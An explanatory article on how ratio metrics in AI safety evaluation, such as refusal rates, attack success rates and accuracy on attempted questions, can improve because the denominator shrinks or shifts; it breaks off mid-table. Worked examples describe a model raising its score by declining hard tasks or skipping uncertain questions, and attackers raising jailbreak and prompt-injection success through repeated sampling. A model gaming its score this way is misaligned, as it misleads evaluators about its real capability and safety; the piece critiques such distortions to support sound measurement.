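# Ratio metrics that improve because the denominator shrinks, in AI safety measurement

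## What a ratio reports and how its denominator can improve it

A ratio metric divides one number, the numerator, by another, the denominator. Many of the headline figures on AI safety take this form. Developers publish the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. Security testers publish an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Other examples are incidents per deployment, cost per token (a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes) and human reviewers per AI agent (a model that carries out tasks largely by itself).

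People use ratios because raw counts are hard to compare. Ten harmful replies are a much higher rate in a service with a hundred users than in one with a million. When the numerator counts harms, the natural denominator is exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) defines a rate this way. Ratios can also be more sensitive than counts. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) drew on thousands of product experiments at Microsoft and found that a ratio such as clicks per display usually picks up smaller changes than a raw click count, because it can only vary between 0 and 1.

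A ratio leaves out information about size. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares two equal benchmark results, a refusal rate of 0.9 on prompts about sexual content and 0.9 on prompts about violence and extremism. After weighting each by how often such requests occur in real use, the expected frequency of harmful exposure differs by an order of magnitude.

A ratio can also improve because its denominator changes. The US unemployment rate, which divides the number of unemployed people by the labour force (everyone working or looking for work), fell to 4.0% in November 2026, a month when employers shed 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. If that is right, the rate improved without anyone's chances of finding work improving.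 Safety ratios can mislead in the same way. A denominator-driven improvement is an improvement in a ratio that disappears when the analyst keeps the set of cases, tasks or work being counted fixed.

### How the two counts move a ratio

Write R = N/D, where N is the numerator and D the denominator. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so between any two dates or any two versions of a system

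Δ log R = Δ log N − Δ log D

where Δ means "the change in". A ratio rises when its numerator grows proportionally faster than its denominator, or shrinks proportionally more slowly.

One of the Microsoft experiments illustrates the identity. Engineers moved a block of links from near the bottom of the MSN home page to a higher position. Clicks on the block rose by 74% and displays of it by 200%. In natural logs, the change in clicks per display is 0.554 minus 1.099, or −0.545, which is a fall of about 42%. Dmitriev and colleagues report 40% because their metric averages each user's rate, while the identity is exact only for a ratio of totals. Revenue rose and the experiment was a success, but anyone reading only the ratio would have cancelled it. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) describes the same problem at the video platform ShareChat,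 where likes per video play can fall while likes and plays both increase.

If the change under study does not affect the denominator, Δ log D is zero and the ratio's entire change comes from the numerator. Experimenters call this condition the stable denominator assumption. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows how this works for days of activity divided by days since a user joined a trial. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) cautions against making the assumption too readily and recommends studying the numerator and denominator separately wherever it fails.

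Ratios need particular caution in AI evaluation because the system under test often affects what enters the denominator. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a simulated decision-making policy divided into 72 units. A unit could receive a score only if the policy's behaviour had generated enough evidence about it. Of the 72 units, 55 passed a first check and 54 of those passed a second. Coverage, the share of all eligible cases that a score is based on, is therefore 75% for any score over the 54. If a later version of the policy avoided its weak spots, both the coverage and the score would change.

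### Three routes to a better figure

A ratio improves most simply when its denominator shrinks and its numerator stays the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models. One test asks a model to match software vulnerabilities with their root causes. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, gave 1,000 responses, but the scoring program could read only two, both of them correct. The program left unreadable responses out of the denominator, so the model scored 100%. Its score over all 1,000 questions would have been 0.2%.

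Exclusion means improving a ratio by removing unfavourable cases from the count, which usually lowers the numerator too. Users leaving a product can have the same effect. *Ratio metrics* (2014), a blog post from inside the music service Spotify, gives the example of the skip rate, the share of songs that listeners skip. A bad change to the product may drive away the least committed listeners, who skip a lot, and so improve the skip rate.

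Dilution lowers a harm or cost rate by adding easy or harmless cases to the denominator. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts, a rate of 1%. Its developer then builds the same model into a spreadsheet program, which sends it another 1,000 prompts, nearly all of them about formulas. Two of the new prompts also get harmful replies. The rate is now 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%, a fall of 40%, although the number of harmful replies has risen by a fifth. The lower rate is accurate for the average prompt, but it is not evidence that the model has become safer.

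A smaller denominator makes a system look better when a high ratio is good, as with tasks solved, while a larger one does so when a low ratio is good, as with harms per prompt. A shrinking denominator can also make a harmless change look bad. In another MSN experiment, links opened in a new browser tab, and the average time to load the home page rose by 8.32%, although nothing had become slower. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to the page, so the quick reloads it used to trigger disappeared, and total page loads fell by 7.8%. Multiplying the two changes (1.0832 × 0.922) gives 0.999, so total loading time had hardly changed but was divided among fewer loads.

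### When removing cases raises a score

It is possible to say exactly when exclusion pays. Start with N successes in D cases and drop d cases, n of which were successes. The ratio rises if

(N − n)/(D − d) > N/D

Multiplying out gives DN − Dn > DN − Nd. Cancelling DN leaves Nd > Dn, which is the same as

n/d < N/D

Dropping cases therefore raises the ratio exactly when the success rate among the dropped cases is below the overall rate. This can happen even if some of the dropped cases are successes.

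For example, a model that solves 700 of 1,000 tasks scores 70%. A new version declines 150 hard tasks, 30 of which the old version solved, and performs as before on the rest. The old version's success rate on the declined tasks was 20%, below its overall 70%, so by the rule, the score should rise. The new version solves 670 of the 850 tasks it attempts, which raises its score to 79% even though it solves 30 fewer tasks.

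For a harm rate, the inequality is reversed. The rate falls when harm is more common among the dropped cases than overall, or less common among the added cases than overall. Adding cases can therefore lower the rate even if some of them are harmful, as with the two bad replies in the spreadsheet example.

The rule also applies to the unemployment example, where the effect of a shrinking labour force depends on who left. The rate was about 4.1% before the fall, so people leaving the labour force could lower it only if more than 4.1% of them had been unemployed. If all 178,000 had been employed, their exit would have raised the rate.

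### The fixed-set test

We can test whether an improvement came from a smaller denominator by scoring the old and new versions on the same set of cases and checking whether the improvement remains. The task example has two natural sets. On the 850 tasks that both versions attempted, each solved 670, or 79%. On the original 1,000, with declined tasks counted as unsolved, the score falls from 70% to 67%. The improvement disappears on both sets, but only the second shows that the new version solves fewer of the original tasks.

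Ratios that do not count test cases should be compared over a fixed amount of work. A firm with 10 reviewers and 200 agents has one reviewer for every 20 agents. If it merges the agents into 100 that each do twice as much, the ratio improves to one for every 10, but each reviewer still has the same amount of work to review.

Medicine has long known this problem as the Will Rogers phenomenon. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* describes it as an apparent improvement in a group's outcome with no actual improvement for any individual patient. It happens when better scans move patients from one cancer stage to another. Suppose 80 of 100 early-stage patients survive, and 20 of 100 late-stage patients. New scans reveal that 20 of the "early" patients, of whom 10 will survive, belong in the late group. Early-stage survival becomes 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and late-stage survival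 becomes 30 out of 120, or 25%. Both rates rise, although the same 100 people survive. The fixed-set test, applied to all 200 patients, gives 50% survival before and after. Staging errors can affect real survival figures too. Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a review of a quality metric in lung cancer surgery, describe a registry study of 16,800 patients whose examined lymph nodes showed no cancer. Survival was better the more nodes had been examined, up to roughly 11 to 16, and the study's researchers attributed the pattern to fewer staging errors, not to any effect of treatment.

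The test only catches errors in the denominator. Gemma-4's original score of 0.2% on the vulnerability questions had the right denominator but was still a poor measure of what the model knew, because the scoring program could not read its replies. When Berriche and colleagues reran the questions with a consistent method for reading answers, the model scored 70.9%.

### Why the arithmetic does not settle the cause

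It would be convenient to compute Δ log N and Δ log D and attribute the change in the ratio to whichever is larger. The table makes this comparison, in natural logs, for the examples so far and for one more, in which an evaluator replaces the 150 hard tasks with 150 easy ones and the model solves 140 of them.

| Case | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio | Δ log N | Δ log D | Δ log R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
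| MSN links moved up the page | ×1.74 | ×3.00 | ×0.58 | +0.554 | +1.099 | −0.545 |
| Unreadable answers dropped | 2 → 2 | 1,000 → 2 | 0.2% → 100% | 0 | −6.215 | +6.215 |
| Hard tasks declined | 700 → 670 | 1,000 → 850 | 70% → 79% | −0.044 | −0.163 | +0.119 |
| Harmless prompts added | 10 → 12 | 1,000 → 2,000 | 1% → 0.6% | +0.182 | +0.693 | −0.511 |
| Hard tasks swapped for easy ones | 700 → 810 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 70% → 81% | +0.146 | 0 | +0.146 |

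In the last row the denominator has not moved at all, and the identity credits the whole gain to the numerator. Yet the model is no better at any task. The size of the denominator stayed the same while its contents changed, and only a comparison on fixed tasks would catch that. (Analysts have methods for splitting a change into a part due to better rates and a part due to a different mix of cases.)

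It is just as easy to wrongly dismiss a real improvement because the denominator shrank. Suppose harmful replies fall from 10 in 1,000 prompts to 2 in 900 because a developer has closed a product that received 100 prompts and produced 8 of the harmful replies. The closure may have ended those 8 harms, in which case the improvement is real and still appears when the original 1,000 prompts are used as the denominator, with 2 harmful replies instead of 10. Or the users may have moved to another product whose logs nobody includes, and the harms continue there. The counts are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out where the missing 100 prompts went.

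That is a question about causes, and an identity is true whatever the causes are. Climate researchers face the same limit with the Kaya identity, which writes carbon dioxide emissions as population × output per person × energy per unit of output × emissions per unit of energy. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020) objects that this is "only a mathematical identity" and does not directly allow for interactions between its terms. The terms of a ratio interact too. On the MSN page, the extra displays presumably produced the extra clicks, so treating the two changes as separate contributions misdescribes what happened.

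Economists disagreed about the November jobs figures for much the same reason. Berger (2026) argued in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force was probably not shrinking and that press coverage had wrongly discounted the fall in unemployment. He noted that the share of prime-working-age people in work was unchanged at 80.70%. That ratio's denominator is more stable, because people who stop looking for a job are still counted in the population. But the unchanged share also fits Rainey's account, because an unemployed person who gives up looking lowers the unemployment rate without changing the employment share. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* a third view, also consistent with the arithmetic, that the economy may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

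### Noise, missing denominators and Goodhart's law

Sampling noise can also move a ratio when nothing real has changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model answering the same question differently across runs and noise from the sample of questions used. Both kinds are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and averaging over more runs or more questions reduces them. A shrinking denominator moves the ratio in one direction, so averaging does not remove its effect. In the 1,000-task example, treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 2 points on their difference. The nine-point gain is more than four times that, so it would easily pass an ordinary significance test. With ten times as many tasks in the same proportions, the gain would look even more certain.

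Wang recommends comparing models on exactly the same questions, mainly because this reduces noise and makes the comparison more sensitive. He gives the example of two students, one who took this year's exam and one who took last year's, which may have been easier. Using the same questions also keeps the denominator from shifting, provided that unanswered questions stay in the count.

A missing denominator is a separate problem. Santoro's main complaint is that nobody knows the exposure for most uses of AI, so a doubling of reported harms could reflect worse systems, better reporting or more use. Without exposure data, no one can calculate the rate, so there is no published figure that a change in the denominator could improve.

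Goodhart's law is the idea most closely related to this effect and the easiest to confuse with it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975, was about monetary policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the familiar wording in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, lists four mechanisms behind the law, including an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, and optimisation strong enough to push the measure outside the range where the correlation held.

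Denominator-driven improvement differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns what happens to a measure under pressure, because a change in which cases are counted can raise a ratio without anyone trying to raise it. Nobody at MSN was trying to change the number of back-button reloads, and Gemma-4's 100% came from a rule for handling unreadable text. Goodhart's law can also apply when the denominator stays the same. For example, a developer can completely spoil a test by training a model on the answers, even though every question is still counted. Both problems occur together when a team under pressure to raise its share of solved tasks starts sending the hard ones elsewhere.

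## Refusal rates and attack success rates: which prompts are counted

A refusal rate normally comes from a test set, a list of prompts that an evaluator has written or collected in advance. The evaluator therefore decides what goes into the denominator, and two evaluators can report very different rates for the same model without either of them miscounting. Three rates are in common use:

refusal rate = harmful prompts the model refused ÷ all harmful prompts in the test

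false refusal rate = acceptable prompts the model refused ÷ all acceptable prompts in the test

attack success rate = adversarial attempts judged successful ÷ all adversarial attempts

A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the model should have answered. Developers usually call it an over-refusal. The judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded may be a person, a text-matching program or another language model.

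Refusal and false refusal rates have separate denominators and need to be read together, because a model that refused every prompt would score 100% on both. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had reported the opposite trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but had more false refusals.

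### Ambiguous prompts and unreadable replies

Many prompts are neither clearly harmful nor clearly acceptable. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine might come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Suppose a model refuses 588 of 600 clearly harmful prompts, 10 of 1,000 clearly acceptable ones and 240 of 400 ambiguous ones. The refusal rates for harmful and acceptable prompts both depend on how the evaluator classifies the ambiguous ones.

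| Ambiguous prompts | Refusal rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as harmful | 828/1,000 = 82.8% | 10/1,000 = 1% |
| Counted as acceptable | 588/600 = 98% | 250/1,400 = 17.9% |
| Left out | 588/600 = 98% | 10/1,000 = 1% |

Leaving them out gives the best figure in both columns, with 80% coverage. A developer who narrowed the definition of "harmful" between two releases could report a rise from 82.8% to 98% even if the model had not changed.

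Evaluators also make the opposite mistake and label harmless prompts as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare ways of attacking language models. Chu and colleagues had recorded success rates from 31% to 52%, depending on the model, even with no attack applied. Some of the prompts were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would still have an attack success rate of 90% on this category.

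Replies can drop out of the count too. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and the judge cannot score 20 of the replies, perhaps because they are garbled. The attack succeeds in 20 of the other 80. The attack success rate is 25% if the tester discards the unscored replies, 20% if they count as failures and 40% if they count as successes. Without knowing what the unscored replies contain, the tester can only give the range from 20% to 40%.

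Some filtering is legitimate. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study in which the judge had marked replies as harmful when they contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker. The researchers removed those replies, which corrected the numerator. In a rate per attempt, though, an empty reply is still a failed attempt and should be counted in the denominator.

### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

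Evaluators often build a test from prompts that earlier models failed on, because easy prompts no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that attacker models generated against past GPT models. OpenAI notes that lower scores for its older models on this set are therefore expected.

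Two equally robust models can have very different refusal rates if an evaluator counts only the prompts that one of them failed on. Suppose each model wrongly answers 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, with only 10 of those prompts in common. Both models have a refusal rate of 90% on the full set. If the evaluator keeps only the 100 prompts that the older model answered, the older model's refusal rate drops to 0%, while the newer model's is still 90%.

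OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts came from attacks on earlier models, part of that gap reflects how OpenAI chose them. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks, but it does not remove any bias against the older models.

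### False refusals as a share of what?

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests in a month. Of these, 2,000 touch on sensitive subjects but should be answered, and the model wrongly refuses 500 of them. The false refusal rate is 25% of these sensitive requests, or 0.5% of all requests. If ordinary traffic then doubles from 98,000 requests to 196,000, dilution lowers the rate over all requests to about 0.25%, even though the model still wrongly refuses the same 25% of sensitive requests.

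Both denominators are useful. The 0.5% refusal rate fairly describes the average request, but a doctor or a security engineer, whose questions are mostly sensitive, will be refused at a rate much closer to 25%.

Published figures for Claude Fable 5 differ even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, gives Fable 5 a false refusal rate of 0.01% through the programming interface and 0.59% in the consumer app. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. (Testers also disagreed about whether a declined question should count as a wrong answer.)

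These figures are compatible. Anthropic's benign prompts cover 16 policy areas, while Vals AI's figure covers two subjects for which Anthropic had added special safeguards. Anthropic also ran its test without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so its figure measures the model's own refusals. The outside testers' results also reflect the safeguards.

The same events can give different rates depending on the unit counted. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a Fable 5 safeguard that triggered in 0.03% of queries but 0.1% of organisations. An organisation sends many queries, and presumably counts if any of them triggers the safeguard.

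### Filters in front of the model

Developers often use a classifier, a smaller model, to screen requests before they reach the main model. This changes which prompts the main model receives, so its refusal rate can look worse while the product becomes safer.

Suppose users send a model 1,000 harmful requests, 900 obvious and 100 subtle. The model refuses 855 of the obvious requests and 50 of the subtle ones, so its refusal rate is 90.5% and it gives 95 harmful answers. The developer then adds a filter that blocks all 900 obvious requests. Only the subtle requests now reach the model, which still refuses 50 of them, so its refusal rate drops to 50% even though harmful answers have fallen from 95 to 50. With all 1,000 requests as the denominator, the share stopped by the filter or the model rises from 90.5% to 95%.

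A filter can also send requests to a different model. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts during coding tasks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and no attack on them succeeded.

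The 9.26% is the relevant figure for someone using that configuration, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8. Zero out of 369 is also not a good estimate of how Fable 5.1 would have done on the whole test, because the filter selected those 369 requests and they may have been easier to handle.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish test results from both before and after safety measures are applied. Their main concern is that a model may look safe only because it lacks dangerous knowledge. In their tests of older models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 scored 70–75% on a test of the underlying knowledge, compared with 45% for Gemini, so a failure of o1's safeguards would matter more. Publishing separate results for the model and the full system would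 also help when the system uses filters, provided that both results count all the harmful requests in the denominator.

### Attempts and prompts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of m attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1% and m = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A tester who made 100 attempts on each of 100 such prompts would expect about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, and about 63 prompts with at least one success. The attack success rate would be about 1% if the denominator is attempts and about 63% if it is prompts.

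The rate per prompt is more relevant than the rate per attempt when an attacker can retry freely and needs to succeed only once, but less relevant when retrying is difficult or risky. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot make hundreds of attempts without raising the chance of detection.

The formula cannot convert one published average into the other, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose one prompt in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on each prompt produce a success on only one prompt, not the 63 given by the formula. For a given average, the expected share of prompts with a success is highest when all prompts are equally easy, so applying the formula to an average gives an upper limit on that share.

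Anthropic publishes both rates for prompt injection tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario. The table shows results without the specialised detectors that Anthropic adds in its products. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
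| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 39.8 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 1.9 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4.2 of 14 |

In coding, Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt is more than three times that of Opus 5, but attacks succeeded against it in only four more scenarios. In computer use, which model has the lower attack success rate depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Fable 5.1 had two successful attacks in two scenarios, while Opus 5 had five in a single scenario. Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as indistinguishable from noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence.

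Repeated runs raise the same problem for refusal rates. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The model refused in about 551 of the 610 runs, or 90.3%. The other 59 runs could have come from six prompts or from 59 different ones. In the first case, the developer has a few specific gaps to fix, but in the second, almost any of the prompts would get past the model if a user sent it ten times.

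### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the resources available and the definition of success. In their account, comparing rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each published rate must accurately measure its probability (measurement validity).

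They illustrate a failure of coherence with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. They find the same fault in work by Huang and colleagues, who reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The rival method generated one reply per prompt. Huang and colleagues' method generated 392, selected the most promising and counted the prompt as a success if that reply was judged harmful. If each reply to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be.

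To see how much of the gain came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 settings that control how the model selects its words. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 0.2 under all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more varied.

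This happened because more varied replies made success less likely on many prompts but raised it from practically no chance to a small one on others. A prompt that goes from 0% to 2% per reply barely changes the average, but its chance of at least one success in 49 replies rises from 0% to 63%. A prompt that falls from 90% to 80% per reply is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 replies.

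The researchers also put Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no special method. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods that Chu and colleagues had tested scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different judges, but it is a strong reason to test any new method against simple repetition. The 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model does harm, because the prompts include the questions about website subscriptions.

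A comparison can be coherent and still fail on measurement validity. The mislabelled prompts are one cause and errors by the judge are another. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The fixed-set test would not reveal this error, since both systems face identical prompts, but checking a sample of each system's replies by hand would. In practice, another research team found that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful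 one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

### Refusal figures in two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published the system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart in September 2026. The main refusal tests in the two cards have different denominators.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | Single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Difficult conversations based on real use, where existing models had responded poorly |
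| What counts as a success | The reply does not facilitate the harm | The reply and any actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies |
| False refusals | Share of benign prompts, from the same areas and languages, that the model declined | A chart of helpfulness on legitimate requests against safe handling of harmful ones |
| Safeguards around the model | Off | Off |

Both companies count safe responses that redirect the user as successes, along with outright refusals. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 through the programming interface with no system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model), and 99.53% in the consumer app, which has one. With the app's system prompt, the rate of harmful responses was about an eleventh as high, while the false refusal rate was 0.34% rather than 0%.

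OpenAI warns that error rates on its test are not representative of average production traffic. Differences between its scores and Anthropic's would mostly reflect how difficult each company's prompt set is.

Comparing one company's scores over time is also risky. OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic says that routine updates to its evaluations have changed the results for its older models. Both companies publish new scores for older models alongside those for the latest model, and these are better for comparison than figures from previous cards. For example, when Anthropic revised an automated test of its cyber safeguards, it removed two tasks, added seven and reran the test on four models.

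An overall refusal rate also depends on how many prompts cover each subject. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to prompts about illegal substances. The gap would have been smaller if the set had contained fewer of these prompts.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass/fail proportions. It weights each subject by its real-world frequency to correct for the mix of subjects in the test set. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which gives weighted estimates of about 1 and 7 harmful exposures per 100,000 queries, respectively. The method assumes that test prompts are as hard to refuse as real ones, which is doubtful for sets that evaluators deliberately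 made difficult.

The two companies come closest to a shared denominator on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 attacks and OpenAI on 1,810, and both give the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. That chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. For Astra it was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, older Claude models answered 23% of the requests in Fable 5.1's test in its place. Gray Swan collects its attacks in public competitions, and models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic left such models out of its comparison. The comparison does include Qwen 3.8, which has no results for computer use, the setting where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred.

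## Scores that leave out unanswered questions and discarded runs

An evaluator sets the denominator of a refusal rate by choosing the prompts. In many tests of knowledge and skill, the denominator depends instead on which questions the model answers and which runs the evaluator keeps. A model can then score higher by answering fewer questions, and an evaluator can raise a score by discarding runs.

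### Accuracy among attempted questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, each with a single agreed answer. A grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The marks give two percentages:

overall correct = correct answers ÷ all questions

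correct given attempted = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The second is accuracy among attempted questions, and its denominator leaves out every question on which the model did not commit to an answer. The table gives results for four of the paper's eight models. Coverage is the share of questions attempted.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Coverage | Correct given attempted |
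|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 99.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 60.4% | 38.8% |

(Wei and colleagues print 38.0% for GPT-4o in the last column, but 38.2 ÷ 99.0 is 38.6%.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about six points higher than GPT-4o on attempted questions but nine points lower on all questions. Claude 3 Opus roughly ties with GPT-4o on attempted questions, although it answered far fewer correctly. A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by skipping any question where its chance of being right is below that accuracy. If only this score counted, a model would do best by answering the one question it is most likely to get right and skipping the other 4,325.

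The grader also affects the denominator. In SimpleQA, a reply counts as not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. If a model replies "some time in autumn" when asked for an exact date in October, the question is therefore left out of the denominator. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on only two, so this was probably a small problem in their results, though it may be larger for models that write longer answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, lists replies on which graders disagreed, in some cases about whether the model had attempted the question. The measure has spread to other tests, including *OpenHuEval* (2025), which covers knowledge specific to Hungary.

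### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

A model that can rank questions by its confidence can answer only those above any chosen cutoff. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of attempted answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions attempted (coverage) as the cutoff falls.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, sorted into five groups of 200 from most to least confident.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Coverage if it stops here | Risk if it stops here |
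|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 190 | 10 | 20% | 10/200 = 5% |
| 2 | 170 | 30 | 40% | 40/400 = 10% |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 120/600 = 20% |
| 4 | 80 | 120 | 80% | 240/800 = 30% |
| 5 (least confident) | 40 | 160 | 100% | 400/1,000 = 40% |

Plotting the last two columns gives the curve:

```
Risk
40% |                             *
35% |
30% |                       *
25% |
20% |                 *
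15% |
10% |           *
 5% |     *
 0% +-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+
    0    20    40    60    80    100
              Coverage (%)
```

The developer of this model could truthfully report 95% or 60% accuracy on attempted questions, depending on how many questions the model answers. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, the curve would be flat at 40%, and answering fewer questions would not raise accuracy.

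Only the ranking of the questions affects the curve. A model that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every question has the same curve as one that does not, but it will answer more questions than it should. Wei and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested for it. They also asked each question 100 times, and accuracy rose with how often a model repeated its most frequent answer, so these models had some information for ranking questions.

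A published pair of coverage and risk figures is a single point on the curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 65% coverage and 55.5% risk, while GPT-4o has 99% and 61.4%. To compare them, we would need to know GPT-4o's risk at 65% coverage, if it also skipped the 34% of questions it was least sure of. GPT-4o would still match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 28.9% correct across all questions if skipping these lost it 9.3 points of correct answers, or about 27% of the skipped questions. It was right on 38.6% of everything it attempted, so it would have drawn level if its confidence ranked the questions even moderately well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six-point lead in accuracy on attempted questions may therefore reflect only a greater willingness to skip questions.

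### Why attempted questions do not make a fair comparison

When a score leaves out unanswered questions, two models that skip different questions are scored on different sets of questions, and the worse model can score higher. Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Model A attempts all of them and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, so it scores 60%. Model B gets only 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones it attempts right, but it scores about 75% because it attempts all the easy questions and only 50 of the hard ones.

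| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Correct given attempted | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
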